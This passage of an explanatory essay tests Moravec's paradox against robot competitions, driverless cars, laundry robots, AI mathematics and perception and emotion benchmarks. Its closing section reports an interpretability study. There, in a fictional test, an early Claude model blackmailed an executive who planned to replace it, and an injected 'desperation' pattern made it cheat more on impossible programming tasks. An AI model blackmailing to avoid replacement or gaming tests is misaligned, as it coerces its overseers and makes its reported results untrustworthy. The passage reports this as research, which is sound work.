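Practice in a simulator also takes little time, and falls break nothing. If a computer runs 4,000 copies of a robot at once, each at normal speed, they accumulate about 11 years of practice in a day. For running, a simulator can supply enough practice to replace both of Zador's loops, evolution and individual learning.

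The robots in the 2026 half-marathon were faster than the previous year's, many of which had broken. Fern credited the improvement to engineering and investment and saw no scientific advance in it. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, thought the greatest achievement was keeping the motors cool over such a distance. Honor cooled its motors by circulating liquid through them, using technology from its phones. X-Humanoid's team trains its robots partly on recordings of human movement, and also trains them to get up after a fall.

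### Fifteen chores

The first Games in 2025 disappointed Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust.AI, because he thought people really want robots to do housework. That September, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he set roboticists 15 chores, which he demonstrated himself. The chores were divided into five groups of three, with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal in each group. The robot had to do the chore autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

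Holson chose the chores to expose the limits of the method that was then working best. A person controls a robot remotely, which is called teleoperation, and repeats a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. According to Holson, the person could not feel the forces at the robot's wrists, could do little with its fingers except open and close them, had no sense of touch through them, and could place things only to within one to three centimetres. Robots could already fold towels because folding doesn't require force feedback, dexterous fingers, touch or greater precision. Holson expected tasks with keys, peanut butter and socks to be harder.

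In December 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, which describes its attempt to get robots to do a set of chores. The team started with π0.6, a robot foundation model, which is a neural network trained on data from many robots and tasks. They then fine-tuned the model for each chore by training it further on a small set of examples. Most chores required less than nine hours of data, and turning a sock inside out required about eight.

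The robots earned gold in three of the five groups, for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. They earned silver in the other two, for the sock task and for picking up mock dog mess with a bag. They also made a peanut butter sandwich, which the team thought was harder than using the key, although Holson had ranked it lower.

On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and scored 72% for progress, which gives credit for partly completed chores. If a success counts as 100%, the failed attempts still got about 42% of the way on average (0.52 × 100 + 0.48 × 42 ≈ 72).

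The team also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model, which had been pre-trained on pictures and text but not on robot data. It completed none of the chores and averaged 9% progress. This comparison is more informative than the videos, which show only that a robot did something at least once. It suggests that pre-training on robot data made the difference, and that being able to recognize and name a sock helps little with turning one inside out.

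The robot was physically unable to do two of the gold-medal chores. Its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Physical Intelligence did not count the orange, although Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* seems to have included it in its total of 11 of the 15 chores. IHMC Robotics won bronze for getting a robot through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics won bronze for having one roll up matched socks. Three of the 15 chores remained unclaimed, along with a stricter version of the key task in which the robot uses only one hand.

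Holson had expected the hardest chores to take a year or a year and a half. "I wildly underestimated what's possible," he said of robots with cameras and simple grippers. He cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

An outsider chose the chores, so Physical Intelligence could not pick ones that suited its robots, but it did collect training data for each of them in its own setting. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards coping with such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. Reliability matters even more when a robot must do several tasks in a row. If it succeeds 52% of the time at each of three tasks, and the failures are independent, it will complete all three only 14% of the time.

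### Harder tests in 2026

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson responded with a second set of 15 tasks. None of the original chores had required speed, so this time robots have to catch a thrown egg, hammer in a nail and throw a yo-yo. Other tasks take patience. Holson took so long to put on a duvet cover that he allows robots 46 minutes. Readers had complained that a robot could pass the original cleaning tasks by just waving a sponge, so now it has to remove a ketchup spill without leaving any residue. He described current robots as having the dexterity of a three-year-old and the patience of a computer.

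Other companies soon worked on the original chores. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* described a Chinese company whose robots peeled oranges, unlocked doors and turned socks up to 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's, with 30% fewer training samples. Soon after Physical Intelligence's result, the American company Figure released videos of its own dexterous robots running a system called Helix 02 (*Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*).

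The August Games included 21 contests based on real jobs. A separate contest for robot hands included picking up beans with tweezers, weighing powder and connecting flexible cables. Thirty-eight teams took part in the household contest, which was held in an apartment. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) reports that each robot had to tidy, fold clothes and do the laundry, and interrupt these chores to bring in a parcel. If a person stepped in, the whole run counted as remote control and the score was halved.

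Firefighting gave the clearest result. Nine of the 12 teams that competed failed to finish, according to eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026). At a real fire station, robots had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves, and find and use a fire extinguisher. The organisers placed the substances and chose the valves at random, so no team could rehearse the exact sequence (Sun, 2026, *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*). Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) contrasted the sprint records with the robots' struggles at practical tasks such as hammering nails.

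Robots can still react to some surprises. One played tennis successfully against a person, which requires predicting where the opponent's shots will go. But a ball in flight follows simple physics, and the racket touches it only for an instant.

### Whether hands need a sense of touch

Three months before Physical Intelligence published its results, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were training robots on the wrong data. He mainly criticized Tesla and Figure, which planned to train their humanoids on videos of people using their hands.

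Supporters of that plan point out that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language processing. Brooks replied that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form suited to human perception. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using telephone engineers' research on what a listener needs to understand a call. Image systems used a network structure inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to pass language to one another. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

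Brooks argued that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table and takes about four times as long. Brooks concluded that video alone could not teach robots dexterity, and that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

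Holson had assumed that a robot would need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but Physical Intelligence's robots have none. A camera on the wrist films the fingers from close up. The gripper's rubber tips bend when it squeezes something, and bread gives way when the knife presses on it, so the network can estimate the force from the video. Brooks had used Holson's list of tasks to illustrate how little robot hands could do, so how quickly robots completed most of the tasks counts against his view.

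But Physical Intelligence's results don't refute Brooks's main claim. Its demonstrations came from people teleoperating robots, so the data included the robot's own movements and not only footage of human hands. Brooks had also said in advance that robot hands could look good in a video of one task without generalising beyond it, and Holson made much the same point when he warned about a different sock.

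The match experiment is less decisive than Brooks suggested. The woman did light the match, so fingertip touch made her faster and surer but was not necessary. One of his readers objected that she had learned the task with touch and then lost it, whereas a machine that never had touch could learn to rely on other signals. In his reply to another reader, Brooks gave a better example of someone reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and recognising the right object by feel. A wrist camera would be little use there because the pocket is dark. The evidence so far suggests that vision can replace touch where the camera has a clear view and the robot can take its time, as Holson's rules allowed.

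Both sides have commercial interests. Physical Intelligence develops the kind of model it tested. Brooks runs Robust.AI, which builds wheeled warehouse robots, and Holson works there too.

### Why running came before folding

A running robot can measure most of what it needs to know with sensors in its own body, such as the angles of its joints and the tilt of its trunk. A towel has no sensors, so a robot handling one has to estimate its shape from pictures and revise the estimate every time it pulls a corner. Holson pointed out that a wooden block can rest on one of six sides, while a towel can be bunched up in countless ways, and part of it is always hidden underneath.

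Contact is also simpler for feet than for hands. On a track, feet strike hard, flat ground for a fraction of a second at a time, which a simulator can calculate well enough. A knife spreading peanut butter stays in contact with two soft materials that change shape as it moves. Cloth, grease and wet sponges are much harder to simulate accurately, so engineers mostly collect data for such tasks with real robots, and one robot produces only an hour of data per hour. Scoring rules are also harder to write, because a program can measure a runner's speed directly but has no equally simple way to tell whether a shirt is neatly folded.

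No archive of hand movements exists to make up for this. People have put a lot of text and pictures on the web, but as Physical Intelligence noted, nobody posts instructions for how to move your arm when scrubbing a pan.

The hardware for hands is also worse than the hardware for running. Engineers could give a sprinting robot more powerful motors and leave off parts it didn't need, but a robot that does housework needs those parts. Most robot hands still consist of two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. According to Newman, some robot hands now have 27 separate joint movements, slightly more than a human hand, and some fingertips contain thousands of touch sensors, but the sensors don't survive heavy use. No hand yet combines human levels of flexibility, sensitivity,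 strength and reliability.

Robots would need more than good hands. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, said that to load a dishwasher, a robot has to recognise each object in whatever light the kitchen has, decide how to grip it, find a place for it among the other dishes, and adjust if a plate slips. He thought the hardest part was noticing that something had gone wrong and working out what to do next. Engineers from the robot maker Unitree told Yicai Global that robots at the Games often misidentified targets, failed to grasp them or stopped mid-movement. Newman said a robot also needs to know details of the particular home, such as where people keep the supplies and whether a nursing-home resident's uneven step is normal or the start of a fall.

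Legged robots also have an unsolved safety problem. Today's humanoids keep their balance by making fast, powerful corrections with stiff limbs. If one falls, its legs may still be swinging hard. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it 2³ = 8 times as heavy, so these corrections take at least eight times as much energy. Brooks therefore advised people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base, because a humanoid that loses power falls over.

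### An old skill that machines learned first

Engineers took less time to make robots run than to make them use a key or a butter knife. The long-optimisation argument implies the opposite, because animals ran on legs long before anyone made a tool. Moravec's landscape of human abilities gave no reason to expect either skill first, because it put both at the peaks.

Defenders of the long-optimisation argument can reply that selection never optimised animals for running in a straight line on a flat track. A gazelle has to turn, stop and cross broken ground, on a few kilograms of grass a day and with no help if it is injured. By that standard the robots are still far behind, and the obstacle race is the better test. Like Zador's planes, they are fast but not versatile. Evolution has also produced faster runners than Bolt. In 2012 a cheetah at the Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds.

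This reply is fair, but it means that a machine can master a useful part of a very old skill quite early. The same defence applies to hands, since turning a sock uses eyes and fingers, which also evolved long ago. The age of a skill therefore can't explain why robots' legs improved so much faster than their hands.

The rarity argument does better with this pair, because it predicts the right order if folding counts as a human craft rather than a kind of grasping. But it still gets the larger sequence wrong, since Cassie's outdoor run came more than half a century after the first theorem provers.

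Moravec's observation about that larger sequence therefore still holds despite the sprint records, but some kinds of movement are now easier for robots than others. Engineers made quick progress on the movements that a robot can practise in a simulator, where a fall does no damage and a simple formula can score each attempt.

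## Robots in daily use: cars, laundries and homes

Races and household challenges last minutes or hours, and teams can rehearse for most of them. Daily use is a stricter test. A robot has to work for weeks at a speed that someone will pay for, and its operator soon learns how often a person has to step in. Driverless cars have the longest public record. Driving depends on perception and control, since a car has to notice a cyclist, predict where they will go and brake in time.

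### Cars without drivers

In 2009, Google started a self-driving car project that became Waymo, which still belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the company was operating in 15 US cities by October 2026. The project therefore took 11 years to offer the public driverless rides and another six to reach 15 cities.

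Waymo's service is now large but expensive to run. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, and Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reported that its cars had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cited Bloomberg's estimate that more than 1,200 of the cars were in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million.

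Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using crash rates based on police-reported crashes and the distance people drive in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported, so it also raises the human injury rate. In the 271 million miles Waymo's cars drove without a driver up to June 2026, people driving at those rates would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars had three, or 95% fewer. They had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

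Waymo's advantage was greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The advantage was smaller for rear-end crashes (88 compared with 169), perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but IIHS did its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human one. The two comparisons are only partly independent because both rely on mileage that Waymo publishes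 voluntarily and on crash reports it must file with the federal regulator.

In both comparisons, the cars are safer than the average human driver, but that average includes people who are drunk, sleepy or looking at their phones. The cars may not be safer than a sober and attentive driver. None of the cities gets much snow, and Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

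Another worry is that the cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that 48% of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 were without a passenger. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments were also 82% less frequent.

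The cars still stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California during the same quarter, Hubbard reported, or about once every 200 miles. A remote worker gives the car information about a confusing or unusual scene. Someone who knew only Moravec's paradox might instead have expected the machine to do the thinking and a person to do the seeing and steering.

### What made driving tractable

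Waymo prepares each city in advance. Before a planned launch in Germany, for example, it intended to map the streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Governments did much of the other preparation long before driverless cars, by painting lanes, putting up signals and making everyone learn the same rules.

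The computer in a car also has few movements to control: steering, accelerating and braking. By contrast, Isaac 0, a stationary laundry-folding robot, has at least 19 separate joint movements, going by the description in Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026).

Most importantly, a car doesn't handle objects. It touches the road, and if it touches anything else, it has usually failed. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, made a similar point about a video of his robot skipping down a pavement, saying that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything." *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports Pathak's explanation that people continuously use vision to correct their movements when they pick up a bottle or climb stairs.

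Driving also generates plenty of data. A car can record camera footage and the human driver's responses on every trip, without anyone staging the task. Simulation adds more data, because traffic is easier to simulate than cloth. Waymo says its cars have together accumulated hundreds of human lifetimes of driving experience, on the road and in simulation.

Even so, Waymo has automated driving only within limits. IIHS noted that no existing vehicle can drive itself under all conditions.

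### Towels and the rest of the laundry

Industrial laundries show how much of a chore machines can do without dexterity. Some process up to 100 tons of textiles a day with almost no human intervention. Until recently, though, workers still had to load towels and sheets into the folding machines by hand, according to the International Federation of Robotics article *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023). They had to pick up each limp piece of cloth and present it the right way round. The Munich company Sewts has since built a robot that does this for 500 to 600 textiles an hour.

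Other robots do the folding themselves. The table compares a laboratory robot from *UC Berkeley’s Robot Breaks Speed Record .. for Folding Laundry* with two commercial ones, from *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) and *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026). The companies supplied the figures for the commercial robots.

| Robot | Task | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
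| University of California, Berkeley, 2022 | Crumpled garments | 93% | 30 to 40 an hour (earlier record: 3 to 6) |
| Dyna Robotics, 2025 | Cloth napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% of human speed |
| Gobano Robotics, 2026 | White towels for 18 hours | 99.5% | 68% of a human worker's throughput |

Gobano's robot worked in a French industrial laundry, pulling towels from a heap. At 68% of a worker's throughput, it would fold as many towels in 18 hours as a person folds in a little over 12, so a laundry could get more from it in a day than from one employee on an eight-hour shift. The company's founder wrote that its robots "try, fail sometimes, but eventually get there". The 99.5% therefore probably includes towels that took several attempts, which may partly explain why the robot is slow.

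Dyna's speed is harder to interpret. It folded just over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would need a minute to fold a napkin, which seems very slow even for four folds. Outside tests, the robots do paid work in hotels and laundries, where they run for up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online.

No robot can yet do the laundry reliably from start to finish. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University listed the steps: carry the basket to the machine, sort the clothes, take them out, hang them up, fold them and iron them. Some robots can do more than one laundry task. Taku, for example, loads washers and folds towels, according to its maker in ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026). But engineers cannot simply transfer the missing skills from other robots. Fung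 explained that the movements a robot with rigid arms and overhead cameras uses to fold a shirt may not work for a humanoid, which has different joints and has to keep its balance while it reaches. The Open X-Embodiment project is trying to overcome this problem by pooling more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot.

### What home robots do by themselves

Most robots in homes are still vacuum cleaners. According to Hart's *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (2026), manufacturers have shipped tens of millions of them, while about 7,000 humanoids were in industrial and professional use in 2025.

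More general machines are now on sale. Weave Robotics' Isaac 0 takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry. In July 2026, the company began taking orders for Isaac 1, which it designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. Isaac 1 costs $7,999, or $449 a month. PYMNTS (2026), in *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*, compared it with Neo, 1X's $20,000 two-legged robot. In San Francisco, the company Gatsby charges $150 to have a humanoid clean an apartment. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, described this kind of service as a bet that humanoids can cope with the clutter that earlier machines could not handle.

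DeGeurin noted that the household robot Neo attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely. Because that person supplies the hand movements, Neo gets much more human help than Waymo's cars do. Customers can therefore buy a household robot before anyone has automated the housework.

The best evidence of unattended work in homes comes from Sunday, an American company whose wheeled robot Memo folds clothes. In autumn 2026, Sunday sent Memo to 20 homes it had never been in, without extra training. According to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, Memo folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions over several weeks, with no hardware failures, and worked without teleoperation 99.8% of the time.

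These are company figures, and the households came from a waiting list of people who wanted the robot. Reporting the help as a share of time also makes it look rarer than it was. If each session lasted an hour, 0.2% would be about 15 minutes. The average intervention lasted less than three minutes, so people would have stepped in at least five times in the 121 sessions, which is still a very good record for a robot in a stranger's home.

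Sunday also found a cheaper way to collect data on hand movements. Volunteers do chores in gloves that cost about $200 and have almost the same structure and sensors as Memo's hands, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). The company can therefore record skilled movements without needing a robot for every hour of data. Memo then practises by itself and learns from its mistakes.

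Robots that attempt a wider range of chores do much worse. According to Hart, Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded at 56% of its tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. Its success rate was 67% for making beds but only 40% for tidying toys. Both companies tested their robots in unfamiliar homes, so unfamiliarity cannot be the only obstacle, although the companies may have counted successes differently. A folding robot can bring every garment to the same kind of flat surface and finish with a neat pile, whereas toys come in any shape, lie anywhere in the room and belong in different places.

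Similarly, in warehouses, wheeled robots carry shelves and bins across flat floors, while picking mixed items out of a bin has been much harder to automate. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said that a wheeled robot is better than a humanoid for simply moving an object from one place to another. The wheeled robot's base is stable, so its planner can mostly ignore forces and accelerations.

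### Hard skills or open settings

In all these places, machines do narrow physical tasks in settings arranged for them, but they struggle with general tasks in ordinary homes. Fung attributed much of this to the setting. On a production line, parts can arrive in predictable positions, whereas at home the furniture moves and children and pets get in the way. If that were the whole explanation, these examples would show only that machines do badly wherever surprises are common, whether or not the task is physical, and they would not support Moravec's paradox.

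Arranging the setting makes a physical task much easier, but evidently not as easy as chess. An industrial laundry is about as well arranged as a setting for handling cloth can be, and the robot that folded Gobano's towels stayed in one place and handled one kind of object for 18 hours. Yet in late 2026 it was still a third slower than a person, 29 years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

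A heap of towels is still an open setting, whereas a chess program receives the exact square of every piece. A sceptic could raise this difference as an objection, but it supports much of Moravec's case, because finding the corner of a towel in a camera picture is the kind of perception he thought was hard. A chess program avoids it only because a person or another machine has already turned the board into symbols.

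Driving doesn't fit either explanation well. Streets are full of surprises, such as pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars, and judging how other bodies move is a very old animal skill. Yet Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do. This may be partly because the human standard is low. People didn't evolve to watch a road for three hours after a bad night's sleep, and a computer doesn't get drowsy. Some of the cars' advantage may therefore come from constant attention, even if they see no better than a rested person.

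The difference between driving and tidying toys fits Pathak's explanation better than the other two. Cars and sprinting robots need to touch only the ground, while a robot that tidies has to handle everything it moves. A fairer test would give a robot a full basket of mixed laundry in a room that engineers had arranged for it, with no children, pets or moving furniture. If it still could not take the laundry from the basket through to ironing, the open setting of an ordinary home could not explain the failure.

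## What AI models learned first: reasoning, perception and emotion

Self-driving cars and laundry robots have to see and move at the same time, so researchers can rarely tell from their failures which of the two is harder. With AI models that have no bodies, researchers can study perception separately from movement and compare it with reasoning and emotion. Large language models, the best-known kind, learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of human writing. Many also accept pictures.

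### From trivial theorems to the Riemann hypothesis

Newell recalled that theorem provers in the 1970s could handle only trivial tasks. This was a good reason to doubt that reasoning was easy for machines, but it no longer applied by late 2026.

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many lie below any given number. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count. It had gone unproved for more than 160 years and carried a $1 million prize (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

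On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library certified that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that they confirmed the code proved the right statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

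Claude had months of expert guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The results OpenAI released in October are better evidence of what a model can do by itself, because most came from a single prompt.

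Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that OpenAI had given its model 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and proved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. A program can sometimes find a counterexample by searching through many candidates, but a general proof needs an argument that covers every case.

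Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, noted that in September OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, wrote that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. A few years earlier, people had mocked the leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently.

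In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models had not really succeeded at problems that required creativity. He pointed out that a finite set of known techniques is enough for contests but not for research. The autumn's results have made his first remark out of date. But he also described the models' abilities as uneven within mathematics. That still seems right, since OpenAI's model produced nothing to release on more than 90% of the problems it tried.

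### Was intelligence the hard part?

According to the rarity argument, machines should learn to prove theorems last, because only humans can do it, and only after training. Robots should therefore have been tidying toys reliably long before a model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But in autumn 2026, Figure's robots still failed most of their attempts to tidy toys in unfamiliar homes.

High-level reasoning has not been easy for engineers. They needed about 70 years to get from Newell's Logic Theorist, which was proving theorems in elementary logic in the 1950s, to the Riemann hypothesis. This slow progress is a weak defense of the argument, though, because the argument predicts the order in which machines acquire abilities, and robots have had almost as long to learn housework.

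A better defence is that proving a theorem is only part of technological intelligence, which also involves accumulating knowledge over generations. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, as Torres reported. People developed and recorded that mathematics before Claude learned it. The proof therefore shows that engineers can build a system that extends a civilisation's knowledge, but not that such a system could have accumulated that knowledge from nothing.

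The 2026 results don't rule out that technological intelligence was extremely unlikely to evolve. They do contradict the inference that what was hard for evolution is also hard to build, at least for systems that can learn from what people have already written. The long-optimisation argument fits the results better, since it predicted that theorem-proving would come first. But computers can also check mathematical answers, which might explain the rapid progress in mathematics without any reference to evolution.

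### Reasoning without a body

Some theorists have held that even abstract thought depends on having a body. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in 2000 that people build mathematical ideas out of physical experience. Addition, for example, starts from putting objects into a pile, and the number line from walking along a path. Claude has no physical experience of its own, yet it contributed to a proof that experts had long sought, so the stronger claim that any system needs such experience to do mathematics is false.

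A weaker version of the claim survives, as it did for reasoning about illnesses and heavy boxes. Claude learned from the work of mathematicians who had all handled objects and walked along paths, and their notation may preserve what they gained from doing so. A cleaner test would be to give a system only formal axioms, with no human text, and see whether it arrived at mathematics that people found interesting. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* takes a middle position, arguing that symbols must be connected to something beyond themselves, but not necessarily through a body.

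Reasoning does not seem to give a model bodily skill either. A model can apparently learn a great deal of mathematics without learning physical tasks such as using a sponge, since a vision-language model failed at every one of Physical Intelligence's chores.

### Questions a child could answer

Perception is an old skill that does not always require movement. Google researchers tested it, along with other basic abilities, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another is what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

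For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with new questions that each isolated a single ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, need no expertise and make a model's failure look absurd. They then grouped the questions into 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

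The researchers scored 18 models in two ways. On a single try, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. The stricter score counted a family of questions only if a model answered all four versions correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%.

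The figures are lower partly because small error rates compound. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The top models did much better than that, so their errors must have clustered in certain families. Still, given four tries, each of the five models could solve every family at least once, even those where it was weak.

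Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributed 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% to miscounting objects.

The 73% makes vision look worse than it is, because 316 of the 544 questions included a picture. Even if errors had been spread evenly, those questions would have accounted for 58% of them. If all the non-visual errors came from the 228 text questions, a question with a picture went wrong about twice as often as one without (73/316 compared with 27/228). If some of those errors came from picture questions, the ratio would be higher.

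Letting a model reason for longer before it answered also helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. This is probably because extra steps can catch a mistake in a calculation, but if the model has mistaken a yellow letter for a white one, every later step starts from the wrong colour. Minsky's point about awareness may also apply. People don't work out what colour a letter is by reasoning, so a model that has learned to reason in words may have little reasoning of this kind to imitate.

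None of this shows that people see better than the best models. Four human raters tried the original questions, and the researchers kept those that at least three of them got right. The raters still averaged only 90.8% on one attempt, as Faisal reported, compared with 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For a fair comparison on the stricter score, people would have to answer all 16 questions in each family, and they would probably get bored and make mistakes too.

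AI perception of still pictures has improved greatly since Moravec described it. The Stanford Cart took hours to cross a cluttered room, whereas current models describe photographs of such rooms in seconds. Vision was still among their weakest elementary skills on the exam, but this is a much smaller deficit than the one Moravec described. The exam also leaves out most of what animals use vision for, such as noticing that an object is slipping and catching it.

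### Tests of emotional intelligence

Emotion divides into separate abilities even more clearly than perception does. A system may be able to work out what someone else feels, represent emotions internally in a way that affects its own behaviour, or have drives like an animal's. Models are already very good at working out what people feel, at least in written tests.

In 2025 the psychologist Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The questions describe a situation and ask what someone probably feels or what they should do. In one, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is receiving praise for it, and the best answer is for Michael to talk to his superior. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests.

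The models could have seen some of the questions during training. Schlegel's team also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and gave both the new and original versions to 467 people. The new tests were about as difficult as the originals. A model that had only memorised answers could not easily have written them, which suggests that ChatGPT-4 had usable knowledge of how emotions arise and how people manage them.

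In another 2025 study, Benjamin Nelson and colleagues showed three general-purpose models photographs of actors' faces expressing emotions. Two of the models recognised the emotions about as well as people or better, but fear was a common source of mistakes. The expressions were posed, as with the earlier six-emotion program, so the results are a poor guide to how well a model would recognise real fear in a stranger.

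These tests measure knowledge about emotion, and writing is full of such knowledge. In novels, advice columns and online arguments, people explain why they and others feel as they do. The ability to understand another person's guilt or jealousy is rare in nature and may need concepts that only humans have, but AI models acquired it early, along with fluent language.

### Representations of fear and desperation

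In April 2026, Anthropic researchers who study the internal workings of AI models reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had representations of emotions that influenced its behavior. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. This gave them a characteristic pattern of activity for each emotion, which they could look for when the model processed other text or add to its activity themselves.

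The patterns responded to meaning, not only to emotional words. When researchers raised the dose of painkiller that a user said they had taken from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

The researchers tested whether the patterns affected behaviour in a fictional scenario where Claude, working as a company's email assistant, learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Blackmail became more common when the researchers added the pattern for desperation and less common when they added the one for calm. The desperation pattern also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet.

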